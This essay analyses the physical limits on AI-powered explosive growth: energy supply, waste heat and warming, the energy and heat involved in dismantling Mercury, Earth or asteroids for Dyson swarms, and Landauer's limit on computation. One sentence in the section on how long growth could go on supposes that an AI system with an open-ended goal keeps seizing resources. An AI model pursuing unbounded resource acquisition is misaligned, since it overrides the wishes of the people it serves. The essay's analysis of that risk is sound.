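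The estimate assumes that builders keep using as much oil per machine as in the past. They could switch to natural gas, of which people have used only about 16%, but Binder expects gas to run short when the economy is 8 to 10 times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning just the proved reserves of about a trillion tonnes would release at least as much carbon dioxide as all the fossil fuel burned so far. Total recoverable coal is about ten times the proved reserves.

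Binder therefore recalculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. He assumes one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Power plants still need more capital than the fuel industries they replace, so growth falls from 0.79 per year to the rates below.

| Power source | 2023 costs | Projected 2030 costs | Projected 2035 costs |
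|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

At 2030 costs, the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to between 17 and 19 months. The solar figure looks optimistic because it assumes that factories run day and night, and four hours of storage won't last the night. Solar panels without batteries would allow growth of 0.68, so the result depends heavily on the cost of storage.

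Scarce fuel slows growth but doesn't end it. If producing oil and gas took ten times as much capital, growth with fossil fuels would fall to 0.41, but anyone trying to grow the economy quickly would already have switched to electricity.

Nuclear fusion could replace fossil fuels and has a far larger fuel supply. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, for fusion to meet today's energy use for 25 billion years. By their formula, the deuterium would last about 680 years if energy use grew by 3% a year, and 34 years if it doubled every year.

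### Land for solar power

Sunlight doesn't run out, but collecting it takes land. Binder's panels average 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place. At that rate, supplying the world's present 20 TW would take 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain. Supplying 100 TW would take a quarter of the Sahara, and 1,000 TW would take almost three Saharas. Covering all land, including Greenland and Antarctica, would give about 6,000 TW, or 300 times today's energy use, if all of it were as sunny as Arizona.

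Solar power on land allows a little over eight doublings at most, and far fewer if people want to keep farms and forests. Floating panels could add as many as two more.

Other natural flows of energy are much smaller. Halloy (2025), in *The Physics of Sustainability*, puts the power of all winds at 870 TW, the heat rising from the Earth's interior at 32 TW and the power of all rivers at 7 TW. Even capturing all the wind's power, which is impossible, would let energy use double only five or six times.

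### Waste heat

The Earth radiates more heat to space only when it gets warmer, so waste heat from a growing economy raises its temperature.

Nachtrieb and Smith use a figure of 633 exajoules (billion billion joules) a year for world energy use, an average of 20 TW. About 173,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth, which reflects 30% and absorbs the remaining 121,000 TW. Human energy use is about one six-thousandth of absorbed sunlight. It would reach 1% after 5.9 doublings (61-fold growth) and 100% after 12.6.

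A warm object radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. When the Earth has to shed 1% more heat, its temperature therefore rises by about a quarter of a percent. The surface averages 288 kelvin, or 15°C, so if waste heat is a fraction x of absorbed sunlight,

warming = 288 × ((1 + x)^(1/4) − 1)

Balbi and Lingam (2024) derive this formula in their peer-reviewed paper *Waste Heat and Habitability* and compare it with three danger levels from earlier research. Warming of about 6°C might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide. At 12°C of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people. At about 42°C of warming, the planet could start losing its water to space.

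The table shows the formula's results for energy that adds new heat to the planet, such as fusion. If energy use doubles once a year, the number of doublings is also the number of years until each level is reached.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings from today | Year reached at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | 5.9 | 2163 |
| 9% | 6°C | 9.0 | 2235 |
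| 18% | 12°C | 10.1 | 2259 |
| 72% | 42°C | 12.1 | 2306 |
| 100% | 54°C | 12.6 | 2316 |

At one doubling a year, waste heat would grow from a minor contributor to global warming into a threat to most life in little more than three years. The oceans take time to heat up, so actual temperatures would trail these figures by perhaps a year or two.

The eventual warming would be greater than the formula gives, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36°C of warming, where a climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54°C. Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the 2.7 watts that human greenhouse gases add today. If the climate responds to waste heat as it does to carbon dioxide, this would eventually warm the Earth by about 2°C,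 on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

Ground-based solar power adds less heat because most of the sunlight that a panel catches would have warmed the ground anyway. The only new heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add at most 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. Fusion and fossil fuels add their full amount of heat, because that energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Power beamed from collectors in space also adds its full amount, because that sunlight would have missed the Earth.

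Real panels have a smaller advantage. On desert sand that reflects 35% of sunlight, a panel that reflects 10% and turns 25% into electricity adds one unit of heat for every unit of electricity, about the same as beamed power. On grassland that reflects 20%, it adds 0.4 units. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would release 2.5 units. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect heat that already flows through the climate. This overstates the case for solar power, though panels on darker ground come fairly close. Panels covering all land would generate 6,000 TW. If they added as much heat as electricity, they would warm the planet by about 3.5°C before feedbacks, so a solar-powered economy would run out of land before it reached the worst rows of the table.

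### The Kelvin limit

Nachtrieb, of MIT's business school, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, gave the heat limit a name and an alarming date. Their Kelvin limit is the point at which waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, or 100°C. They write the time until then as

t = k/r

where r is the continuous growth rate of energy use and k is the natural logarithm of how many times larger energy use can get. They calculate k as about 10, which means growth by a factor of 22,000. At r = 0.15, the limit arrives in 67 years.

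Nachtrieb and Smith apply the rate of 0.15 to the world's total energy use, but it is the rate at which data centres' electricity use has grown over the past five years. Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only their use grew at this rate, it would take about 40 years longer to reach the limit than total energy use would at the same rate. Total energy use has grown by 2.1% a year since 1964, and at that rate the limit is more than 450 years away.

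The calculation also uses a value of k for a planet that starts at 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, but the limit applies to the surface, which starts at 288 kelvin. Using the surface temperature throughout shortens the 67 years to 62.

Boiling is also far too late a limit for living things. The blog essay *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that 67 years is an upper bound, since people couldn't survive on a much cooler Earth than that. At r = 0.15, warming would reach 12°C after 47 years. (The essay wrongly takes the starting figure to cover only data centres. Correcting this makes the date later, not earlier.)

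The 67-year figure is thus a poor forecast, but the formula works for any growth rate. At Binder's rate of 0.59 per year, waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in seven years. After twelve years, there would be enough of it to cause 12°C of warming. Even at 1% a year, Balbi and Lingam expect an Earth-like planet to become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) objects that energy use has not grown exponentially, and claims that the historical data rule out even steady growth of 1% a year. It also cites ten scenarios by Haqq-Misra and colleagues for human technology over the next thousand years, and technology keeps growing in only four of them. These are good reasons not to extend a growth curve for centuries. They matter less for an economy that doubles every year, because it would reach the same limits in only a decade.

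### Room for a few fast doublings

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* argues that tightening thermodynamic limits prevent AI from causing explosive growth, because computing always requires energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a unit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. The essay adds that real computers can't reach this minimum, least of all when running today's large language models. When computers become more efficient, people use them more, so total energy use still rises.

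Each step could be true and the conclusion still not follow. Each calculation requires a minimum amount of energy, so growth can't be endless, but when it has to stop depends on how much energy is available, which the essay doesn't estimate. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 16 years and the level that would warm the Earth by 12°C in about 27. Growth could therefore be explosive for over a decade while waste heat remained a smaller problem than greenhouse gases are now.

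Erdil and Besiroglu consider it very unlikely that fundamental physical limits would prevent explosive growth this century, and unlikely that shortages of energy, land or capital would. They estimate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People have built on only 1.5 million of about 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

Some of their numbers need correcting. They put sunlight at 44,000 TW, about a quarter of the usual value, and energy use at 40 TW, about twice the usual one. The true ratio of sunlight to energy use is closer to 9,000. (Elsewhere they correctly say that human energy use is about 0.01% of sunlight.) They also say that even 100-fold growth would count as explosive if full automation took 20 years or less. Over 20 years, that averages only 26% a year, which is too slow to count, so the growth would have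 to happen in under 18 years.

A more serious weakness is that Erdil and Besiroglu assume energy use could grow until it matched all the sunlight reaching the Earth. The Earth would be too hot to live on long before then. Energy sources that add new heat allow about six doublings of energy use if people want a climate like today's, and might allow nine or ten if people would accept severe damage. That is still enough for the first part of an industrial explosion, and their conclusion about this century still holds, but growth at these rates could not last for generations.

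People could also cool the planet with reflective particles in the atmosphere or sunshades in space, both of which Balbi and Lingam mention. If these blocked 10% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, waste heat could rise to the same amount without warming the planet on average. This would allow a little over three more doublings of waste heat than stopping at 1%, though crops and solar panels would get less light. Each doubling after that would need twice as much shade. Industry could avoid the limit only by moving off the Earth.

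### More value from the same energy

None of these limits applies directly to GDP, which measures value, so an economy could in principle keep growing after its energy use had levelled off.

World output has grown by a little over 3% a year since the 1960s and energy use by about 2%, so the value produced per unit of energy has risen by only about 1% a year. In an economy that doubles annually, a gain of that size would delay reaching each of the heat limits by a few weeks or months. For energy use to stop rising, the value produced per unit of energy would have to double every year.

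Heavy industry can't keep growing for long without using more energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires, so better methods could at most about double the metal they make from each unit of energy. Lighter designs could make more robots from the same amount of metal, but there is a limit to how light a robot can be.

Computing could grow far more. Erdil and Besiroglu think physical limits would allow computers on Earth to perform 10^40 operations a year, enough to simulate 10^17 human workers. To do this with energy equal to all the sunlight Earth absorbs, the computers would have to be about a thousand times as efficient as the AI servers in Binder's calculation. At that efficiency, 1% of the energy could simulate 10^15 workers, over 100,000 for every person alive today.

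An economy could therefore run much more computation without overheating the planet, and might use some of it to improve goods. Scarce energy wouldn't necessarily stop measured growth. If the energy supply stayed fixed, energy remained a tenth of all spending, and everything else improved by 3% a year, measured growth would be 2.7% a year. But this growth would come from invention and be limited by its pace. The case for the economy doubling every year rests on robots and factories that build more of themselves, and they would need about twice as much energy with each doubling.

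## Calculations for taking planets apart

An industry that moved off the Earth would escape the planet's heat limit, but it would still need matter to build with. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the solid objects people had made and were still using, excluding waste, had a mass of about 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms in 2020. Most of that mass was in buildings and roads, and the total had recently doubled about every 20 years.

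The Earth weighs about 5.4 billion times as much as all human-made objects, so their mass would have to double a little over 32 times to match it. That would take about 32 years at one doubling a year, or about 760 years at 3% annual growth. After 20 doublings, people would have used only 0.02% of the Earth, though that is enough rock to cover all land to a depth of nearly 3 kilometres.

This calculation assumes that the mass of what people own grows as fast as output, which has been roughly true. Human-made objects weighed about 3% as much as all living things in 1900, according to Scimex, a science news service, and weigh slightly more than them today. Their mass has doubled about five times since 1900, while world output has doubled about six times. If mass kept lagging by that much, an economy that doubled every year would need about 40 years instead of 32. The lag could grow, because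 better software and lighter solar panels add output without adding much mass. But the figures for human-made objects leave out mining waste, which grows as ores get poorer.

The calculation shows when an economy would need a planet's worth of matter if nothing slowed its growth. Whether the economy could get that matter depends mainly on energy and heat.

### Dyson and Jupiter

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked what astronomers should look for to find other civilizations. He reasoned that an old civilization would have outgrown its planet and would use most of its star's light. To show that this was "not absurd", he made three estimates for our own solar system.

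Population and industry growing at 1% a year would increase by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need about 10^37 joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's matter, spread over a sphere around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would form a shell 2 to 3 metres thick, with about 2 tonnes of material per square metre. People could live on this shell and power their industry with the sunlight falling on its inner side.

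The shell's distance from the Sun affects its temperature because the shell has to radiate all the Sun's energy from its outer surface. At twice the Earth's distance, it would be about 5°C. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* places the shell at the Earth's distance, where it would be about 120°C.

An economy that doubled every year would grow by a factor of 10^12 in 40 years instead of Dyson's 3,000. But it would still need 800 years of the Sun's full output to take Jupiter apart, however productive its robots were. Dyson wrote that he was describing what might have happened in other solar systems, not predicting what would happen in ours.

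### Mercury in 31 years

Mercury is a much easier target. A planet's binding energy is the energy needed to move all its matter so far apart that gravity won't pull it back together. For a ball of uniform density it is

U = (3/5) × G × M² / R

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass and R is the radius. For Mercury this comes to 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun radiates in 79 minutes.

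In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed using Mercury to build a Dyson swarm that would power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Their plan is a feedback loop in which collectors orbiting the Sun beam power to Mercury, and machines there use it to launch material for more collectors.

The loop starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, where sunlight delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. The panels turn a third of it into useful power, or 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power goes into launching material into space, for example with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into breaking up and reprocessing the material, or is lost. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape from Mercury, so the first panels can power the launch of 33 kilograms a second, or about a million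 tonnes a year.

Half of this material is good enough for collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 3.92 kilograms of reflector per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Half of Mercury would provide that much if spread over a whole sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. A year's launches from the first square kilometre therefore yield about 135 square kilometres of new collectors. These start working five years later, after the material has been processed and moved into orbit.

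We can put these numbers into the formula for construction lags, g = a·e^(−gT). With a at 135 per year and T at five years, growth is 0.98 per year. Power doubles every eight and a half months, despite the five-year cycle, because each square kilometre supplies the energy to build so many others. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The lag formula gives about 35 years from the same assumptions, which is close enough for a calculation this rough.

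Shortening the five-year cycle makes a large difference, as the lag formula shows:

| Time from launch to working collector | Doubling time of power | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 35 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 20 months |

All these times were calculated as if energy were the only thing in short supply. The mines, launchers and robots also have to multiply, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume they can because people can automate any task, including building new factories. Their growth rate of 0.98 per year is at the bottom of the range of 1 to 2 that Binder estimates for a fully automated economy on Earth. If equipment on Mercury multiplied at his lower figure of 0.59 per year, the same growth would take nearly 60 years. For the last row of the table to be achievable, every part of industry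 would have to double faster than Binder's lightest power system, and nobody has designed such an industry for Earth, let alone for Mercury.

Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little because exponential growth completes the swarm in a few cycles anyway. That is true of most of their assumptions. For instance, if the first panels covered a hundredth of a square kilometre, the plan would take only about five years longer. But anything that stopped the growth from being exponential would matter.

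### Heat at the surface

Machines taking Mercury apart would turn some of the power they received into heat, which the planet could lose only by radiating it. The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's entire output ended up as heat on Mercury, the planet's surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, compared with about 5,800 kelvin at the Sun's surface.

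Because new collectors take five years to start working, the plan would have only about 10^24 watts available when the last of Mercury's material left, less than 1% of the Sun's output. But if nine-tenths of that power became heat at the surface, the temperature there would still be about 21,000 kelvin. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin and boil at around 3,000, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

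The essay therefore calculates how long dismantling Mercury would take if the surface had to stay below a given temperature. It assumes one joule of heat for each joule spent on lifting. At 1,000 kelvin, each square metre radiates about 57,000 watts, so all of Mercury radiates 4.2 × 10^18 watts. Radiating away 1.8 × 10^30 joules at that rate takes about 13,500 years.

Even this estimate is too short, because Mercury's surface shrinks as material leaves. Each kilogram also gets easier to lift as the planet's gravity weakens, and for a ball of uniform density the two effects cancel exactly. The planet can therefore lose the same mass every year until nothing is left. At 1,000 kelvin this is about 1.5 × 10^19 kilograms a year, and removing the whole planet takes five-thirds as long as in the simple calculation.

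| Surface temperature | Time with a fixed surface | Time with a shrinking surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,500 years | 22,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 1,400 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 280 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 88 years |

The lower rows seem implausible because machines would have to work on a planet of boiling rock. The top row is also optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg use only a tenth of the power for launching. If the rest became heat at the surface, each joule of lifting would come with nine joules of heat, and taking the planet apart would take about 200,000 years at 1,000 kelvin.

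The heat limit would take effect a little over two decades into the plan, and launches would then continue at a constant rate instead of growing exponentially. By that time the swarm would supply over 200,000 times as much power as people use today. Even if each joule of lifting produced nine joules of heat, every further year of launches would add about 6 × 10^20 watts, or 30 million times today's use. The limit therefore rules out taking Mercury apart in 31 years by this method, but it wouldn't prevent people from building an enormous power supply there.

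### An objection about mirrors

A commenter on Rational Animations' *Let's take over the universe in three easy steps*, the script of a video about the plan, raised a similar-sounding but mistaken objection, that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics. The law only rules out using mirrors and lenses to heat an object beyond the temperature of the light's source, because heat would then flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. At most, mirrors could make the Sun appear to fill Mercury's whole sky.

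The commenter calculated this limit as 2 × 10^18 watts, but used the wrong ratio between the surface areas of the Sun and Mercury. The Sun's radius is about 285 times Mercury's, so its surface area is about 81,000 times as large, and the limit is 4.7 × 10^21 watts. The plan's final power is about 200 times higher than the corrected limit, so the plan would not work if it relied on mirrors pointed at Mercury.

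Sandberg replied in an online discussion that it doesn't. The collectors convert sunlight into electricity or microwaves, then beam the energy to Mercury. Converting the light releases part of its energy as waste heat at the collectors, and the second law allows the rest to make something hotter than the Sun. Physicists already do this with lasers in laboratories. He accepted that waste heat was a problem for mining concentrated in one place and might slow the work down. He was more worried about how to decide which machines to build at each moment, and he suggested doing much of the mining in the asteroid belt.

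### Keeping the heat off the planet

The simplest change would be to process the material in space. Machines on Mercury would only dig up rock and launch it, and the nine-tenths of the energy that goes into processing would become heat somewhere else. Launching would still have to be extremely efficient. To finish in 31 years at 1,000 kelvin, even with launches spread evenly over that period, the machines could release only about one joule of heat for every 700 joules that went into lifting the rock.

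Armstrong and Sandberg note that superconducting launchers could in theory waste almost no energy, but supplying their power would also produce heat. A receiver that turned 90% of a microwave beam into electricity would release one joule of heat for every nine joules of electricity it delivered, and that heat alone would lengthen the disassembly to about 2,500 years.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests a way to avoid beaming power to the surface. Machines would throw rock a few hundred metres up, and a heavy metal scoop in a long orbit would catch it while passing. The energy would come from the scoop's motion, and most of the heat would end up in the scoop, which could cool in space. But the rock would hit the scoop at about 4 kilometres a second, with more than enough energy to melt. The scoop would have to be far heavier than its load, and the essay leaves open how large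 it would need to be and how soon it could be used again.

Storing the heat inside Mercury wouldn't help much. Warming the whole planet by 1,000 degrees would absorb heat equal to only about 9% of its binding energy, and rock conducts heat so slowly that most of the heat would stay near the surface. The launched rock could carry some heat away, but heating it by 1,000 degrees would store only about half a megajoule per kilogram, compared with the 9 megajoules needed to lift it.

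Larger radiators would work if engineers could build them. To radiate as much heat as the lifting energy within 31 years at 1,000 kelvin, Mercury would need more than 400 times its present surface area, and that area couldn't shrink as the planet did. Solid fins of that size would collapse under their own weight. The essay considers hanging heat exchangers from orbital rings, hoops of fast-moving material around the planet that could hold up platforms, but it doesn't estimate how much energy the rings would need.

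Radiators are much easier to build in open space. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that the surfaces that collect energy, use it and radiate it away can be in different places. A swarm still has to get rid of all the energy it uses, as *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) emphasizes, unless it sends some out of the system. But a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has more than 500 million times Mercury's surface area, so heat limits machines in the swarm much less severely than machines on the planet.

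Other ideas in the essay work only if the swarm already exists. With the Sun's full power, people could boil Mercury away by heating it to 97,000 kelvin, hot enough for its atoms to escape its gravity, but they would then have to collect the atoms.

### Lighter collectors

A better solution is to use less of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 3.92 kilograms per square metre because that is how much half the planet would provide, but they expected the reflecting film to be only about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with supporting struts.

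Sunlight pushes on a swarm's collectors, and *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) calculates that each collector must weigh at least 0.8 grams per square metre for the Sun's gravity to hold it against this push. The lightest possible complete swarm at the Earth's distance would therefore weigh about 2 × 10^20 kilograms, roughly a ten-millionth of Dyson's shell. At Mercury's distance, it would weigh only 3.4 × 10^19 kilograms because it would cover a smaller sphere.

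A planet with a surface at 1,000 kelvin can lose 1.5 × 10^19 kilograms a year to launches. The table uses this rate to show how long it would take to launch different masses. These times assume that each joule spent on lifting produces one joule of heat, and that all the launched material is usable.

| Collector weight per square metre | Share of Mercury needed | Years of launches at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|
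| 3.92 kg (Armstrong and Sandberg) | 50% | 11,000 |
| 100 g (as light as Binder's solar film) | 1.3% | 280 |
| 10 g | 0.13% | 28 |
| 0.8 g (the minimum) | 0.01% | 2 |

If only half the material were usable, the times would double. Even then, the lightest swarm would need only about the top 300 metres of Mercury's rock, and the planet would look much the same from a distance.

Nobody knows how close to the minimum a working collector could get. At 0.8 grams per square metre, a sheet of iron would be a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, leaving no mass for struts, wiring or steering. A collector that light would also hover instead of orbiting, because the push of sunlight would cancel the Sun's gravity. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, shows that a swarm of hovering reflectors is normally unstable, though a dense enough cloud of them could in principle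 stabilize itself. His model is simplified and is not yet a design. Collectors of 10 grams per square metre or more could stay in ordinary orbits, and at 10 grams they would still cut the material needed almost 400-fold.

In the online discussion, Sandberg said that he now favoured very light foil collectors, which would need only the largest asteroids and leave Mercury intact.

### Asteroids

The asteroid belt has a total mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, that would come to 57 grams per square metre, enough for a swarm of lightweight collectors but not heavy ones. Ceres, the largest body in the belt, has over a third of this mass and could supply enough material for the lightest possible swarm many times over.

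Asteroids have weak gravity, so lifting a kilogram from Ceres takes only about 0.13 megajoules, a seventieth of what it takes on Mercury, and smaller asteroids require even less. Spreading the work over many asteroids also helps, because each one has its own surface to radiate heat. But sunlight in the belt is about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, so the first collectors would take much longer to generate the energy used to build them, unless someone beamed power to them from nearer the Sun.

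Heat can still be a problem if too much work happens in one place. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) proposes making 6 × 10^18 kilograms of carbon cable on Ceres to hold a giant sunshade. Drones would start by making one tonne a year and double their capacity every year. The paper says 50 years would be enough, though adding up the yearly output gives about 52. The drones would make half of the cable in the final year. If mining and processing took 10 megajoules per kilogram, that year's work would heat the surface of Ceres to nearly 1,600 kelvin. Lifting material off Ceres takes little energy, so the drones could avoid this by moving the raw material into space before processing it.

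### The same sum for the Earth

The same formula gives a binding energy of about 2.2 × 10^32 joules for the Earth, or slightly more if we allow for its dense core. The table compares it with the other bodies, again assuming one joule of heat for each joule needed to take the body apart. The times in the last column don't account for the shrinking surface, so the true times would be longer.

| Body | Energy to take it apart | Time for the Sun to radiate this energy | Time for the body to radiate it at 1,000 K |
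|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres | 7.5 × 10^25 J | 0.2 seconds | 15 years |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10^30 J | 79 minutes | 13,500 years |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10^32 J | 7 days | 250,000 years |
| Jupiter (Dyson's estimate) | 10^37 J | 800 years | 90 million years |

The Sun provides enough energy to take the Earth apart in a week, but machines working on the surface would need about 400,000 years if the surface were kept at 1,000 kelvin, allowing for the planet shrinking as they worked. At 4,000 kelvin they would still need about 1,600 years. These times don't depend on how fast the economy can double. Suppose an economy launched as much mass in its first year as everything people have built so far, and doubled that amount each year. It would reach the limit for 1,000 kelvin after about 14 doublings, and from then on it could launch only the same amount every year. The 32 years from the start of this section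 are therefore far too short for taking the Earth apart by any method that releases this heat at the surface. Doing it faster would require one of the methods that keep the heat off the planet, and lifting each kilogram would take seven times as much energy as on Mercury.

No living thing would survive at 1,000 kelvin. If people instead kept the heat from launching below 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, they could launch about 6 × 10^14 kilograms a year, around half the weight of everything people have built. At about that 1% level, warming from waste heat starts to become comparable to warming from greenhouse gases. Dismantling the Earth at that pace would take about ten billion years, longer than the Sun will keep shining as it does now.

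## Whether growth would turn planets into computers

An economy has no use for a planet's worth of rock unless somebody wants something made from it. Many authors who discuss taking planets apart expect that something to be computers. Their argument depends on five claims:

1. Very fast growth is feasible.
2. Somebody keeps pursuing growth long after everyone could be rich.
3. Growth on that scale takes more matter and energy, not only better designs.
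4. Computation is the main use for that matter and energy.
5. The Earth is not exempt.

If only the claim about the Earth is false, the solar system could fill with computers while people went on living on Earth. Machines might still take the planets apart to build something other than computers if only the claim about computation is false.

### How long growth could go on

The speed of growth matters least for this argument, because slower growth would delay the conversion of planets into computers but not necessarily prevent it. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it. That would take 44 years at one doubling a year and about 1,000 years at 3% annual growth. The heat released by dismantling planets could add many thousands of years.

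Economic growth can't continue forever at any familiar rate. In his essay *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calculated that 2% annual growth would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times larger in 8,200 years. Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. It is hard to imagine what would make an atom so valuable, although no law of physics limits the value people place on one. Karnofsky concludes that we live in an unusual period, which could end in an explosion of growth, a slowdown or a collapse.

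An economy that doubled every year would reach Karnofsky's limit in about 234 years, but distance would slow it much sooner. Once the economy used all the Sun's light, it would need the output of a second star to double again, and the nearest is more than four light-years away. The volume of space that ships can reach at almost the speed of light grows with the cube of travel time. After 100 years, doubling that volume takes another 26 years, and after 1,000 years it takes another 260.

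People might also stop much earlier because they had enough. How soon depends on η, the number in Ramsey's rule for how fast extra consumption loses its value. If η is 2, the benefit of consuming an amount c is −1/c. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 then raises the benefit from −1 to −1/2, which is half of the gain from unlimited consumption. Ten doublings provide 99.9% of that gain. At η = 1.35, the average answer in the survey of economists that Binder cites, ten doublings provide 91%. People with such preferences would have little reason to take planets apart for the remaining 34 doublings.

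Other wants have no such limit. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist can always use more resources, as can a government that wants to stay stronger than its rivals, or an AI system with an open-ended goal. A few such owners would be enough to keep growth going, just as one country that allowed full automation could soon outgrow all those that refused it. The satisfied majority could still prevent this with laws or force, but only if they acted early.

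### What better designs can save

If an economy wants more computation, it could make computers more efficient instead of building more power stations. Landauer's limit sets an end to this for ordinary computers. A memory cell that stores one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the cell in the same state whichever it was in before, and the lost information has to leave as heat. The minimum is

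energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, it comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

The AI server in Binder's calculation performs 3 × 10^16 operations a second on about 12 kilowatts, so each operation uses 4 × 10^−13 joules, about 140 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But an ordinary circuit erases many bits in each operation. If it erases 500, which is only a guess, efficiency could improve about 280,000-fold, or 18 doublings. Computing power could then double every year for 18 years without using more energy, if engineers improved designs fast enough. After that, energy use would have to double every year too.

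At room temperature, all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would be enough to erase about 4 × 10^37 bits a second, and the Sun's entire output would be enough for 1.3 × 10^47. To show how much room computing has to grow, Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computing capacity could rise from 10^21 operations a second today to 10^54. Even if each operation erased only one bit, computing at that rate at room temperature would take the entire output of more than seven million suns. The estimate therefore makes sense only for a civilization spread over a great many stars, unless its computers avoid Landauer's limit.

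Computers might avoid some of the energy use that comes from erasing information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle work without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Such a reversible computer would still have to erase some bits to correct errors. It would also have to run slowly to save energy, because the energy it wastes in each step falls roughly in proportion to its speed. Two reversible computers running at half speed do the work of one at full speed and waste about half as much energy in total. An economy could therefore save energy by building more computers and running them more slowly, which would increase its demand for matter.

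### Computronium and nested shells

Computronium now means matter that computes as well as physics allows, but around 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, two computer scientists at MIT, used the word more narrowly for a material made of many tiny, identical processors. They called the general idea programmable matter because a user could reprogram the same block to simulate different physical systems. Later writers who used the word imagined much larger quantities of the material.

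In the late 1990s, Robert Bradbury described a computer he called a Matrioshka brain, made of Dyson swarms nested inside one another like Russian dolls. The innermost swarm runs on sunlight and gives off heat, the next swarm runs on that heat and gives off cooler heat, and so on outwards. Cold computers have an advantage because Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit, falls in proportion to temperature. At 30 kelvin, a joule could erase ten times as many bits as at 300 kelvin.

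But a cold surface radiates slowly. At a tenth of the temperature, getting rid of the same heat takes 10,000 times the area. A complete shell at 300 kelvin would be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. One at 30 kelvin would be 100 times as far out, nearly six times Neptune's distance from the Sun, and a signal would take about two days to cross it. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, the astronomer Jason Wright found little or no advantage in nesting the shells and concluded that a given mass is generally better used in a small, hot sphere. That is a serious problem for Bradbury's design, though not for the idea of using a star's light for computing.

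### How much a computer weighs

We can use the weight of today's computers to estimate how much matter such a project would need. The computer maker HPE says a rack with 72 of Nvidia's AI processors weighs 3,300 pounds, or about 1,500 kilograms. The rack draws 132 kilowatts, so it weighs 0.011 kilograms per watt. Lenovo sells a newer version that draws 135 kilowatts. The trays that hold its processors and network switches together weigh 675 kilograms, or 0.005 kilograms per watt. The rest of a rack's weight includes the frame, power supplies and cooling pipes.

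Several companies already plan to put computers in space, and SpaceX has asked American regulators to let it launch up to a million data-centre satellites. These computers would also need solar panels and radiators. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that the panels would weigh 8.4 to 17.6 kilograms for each kilowatt of continuous power, and the radiators 2.8 to 5.7 kilograms for each kilowatt of heat they shed. Together, the panels and radiators would weigh at least as much as the servers.

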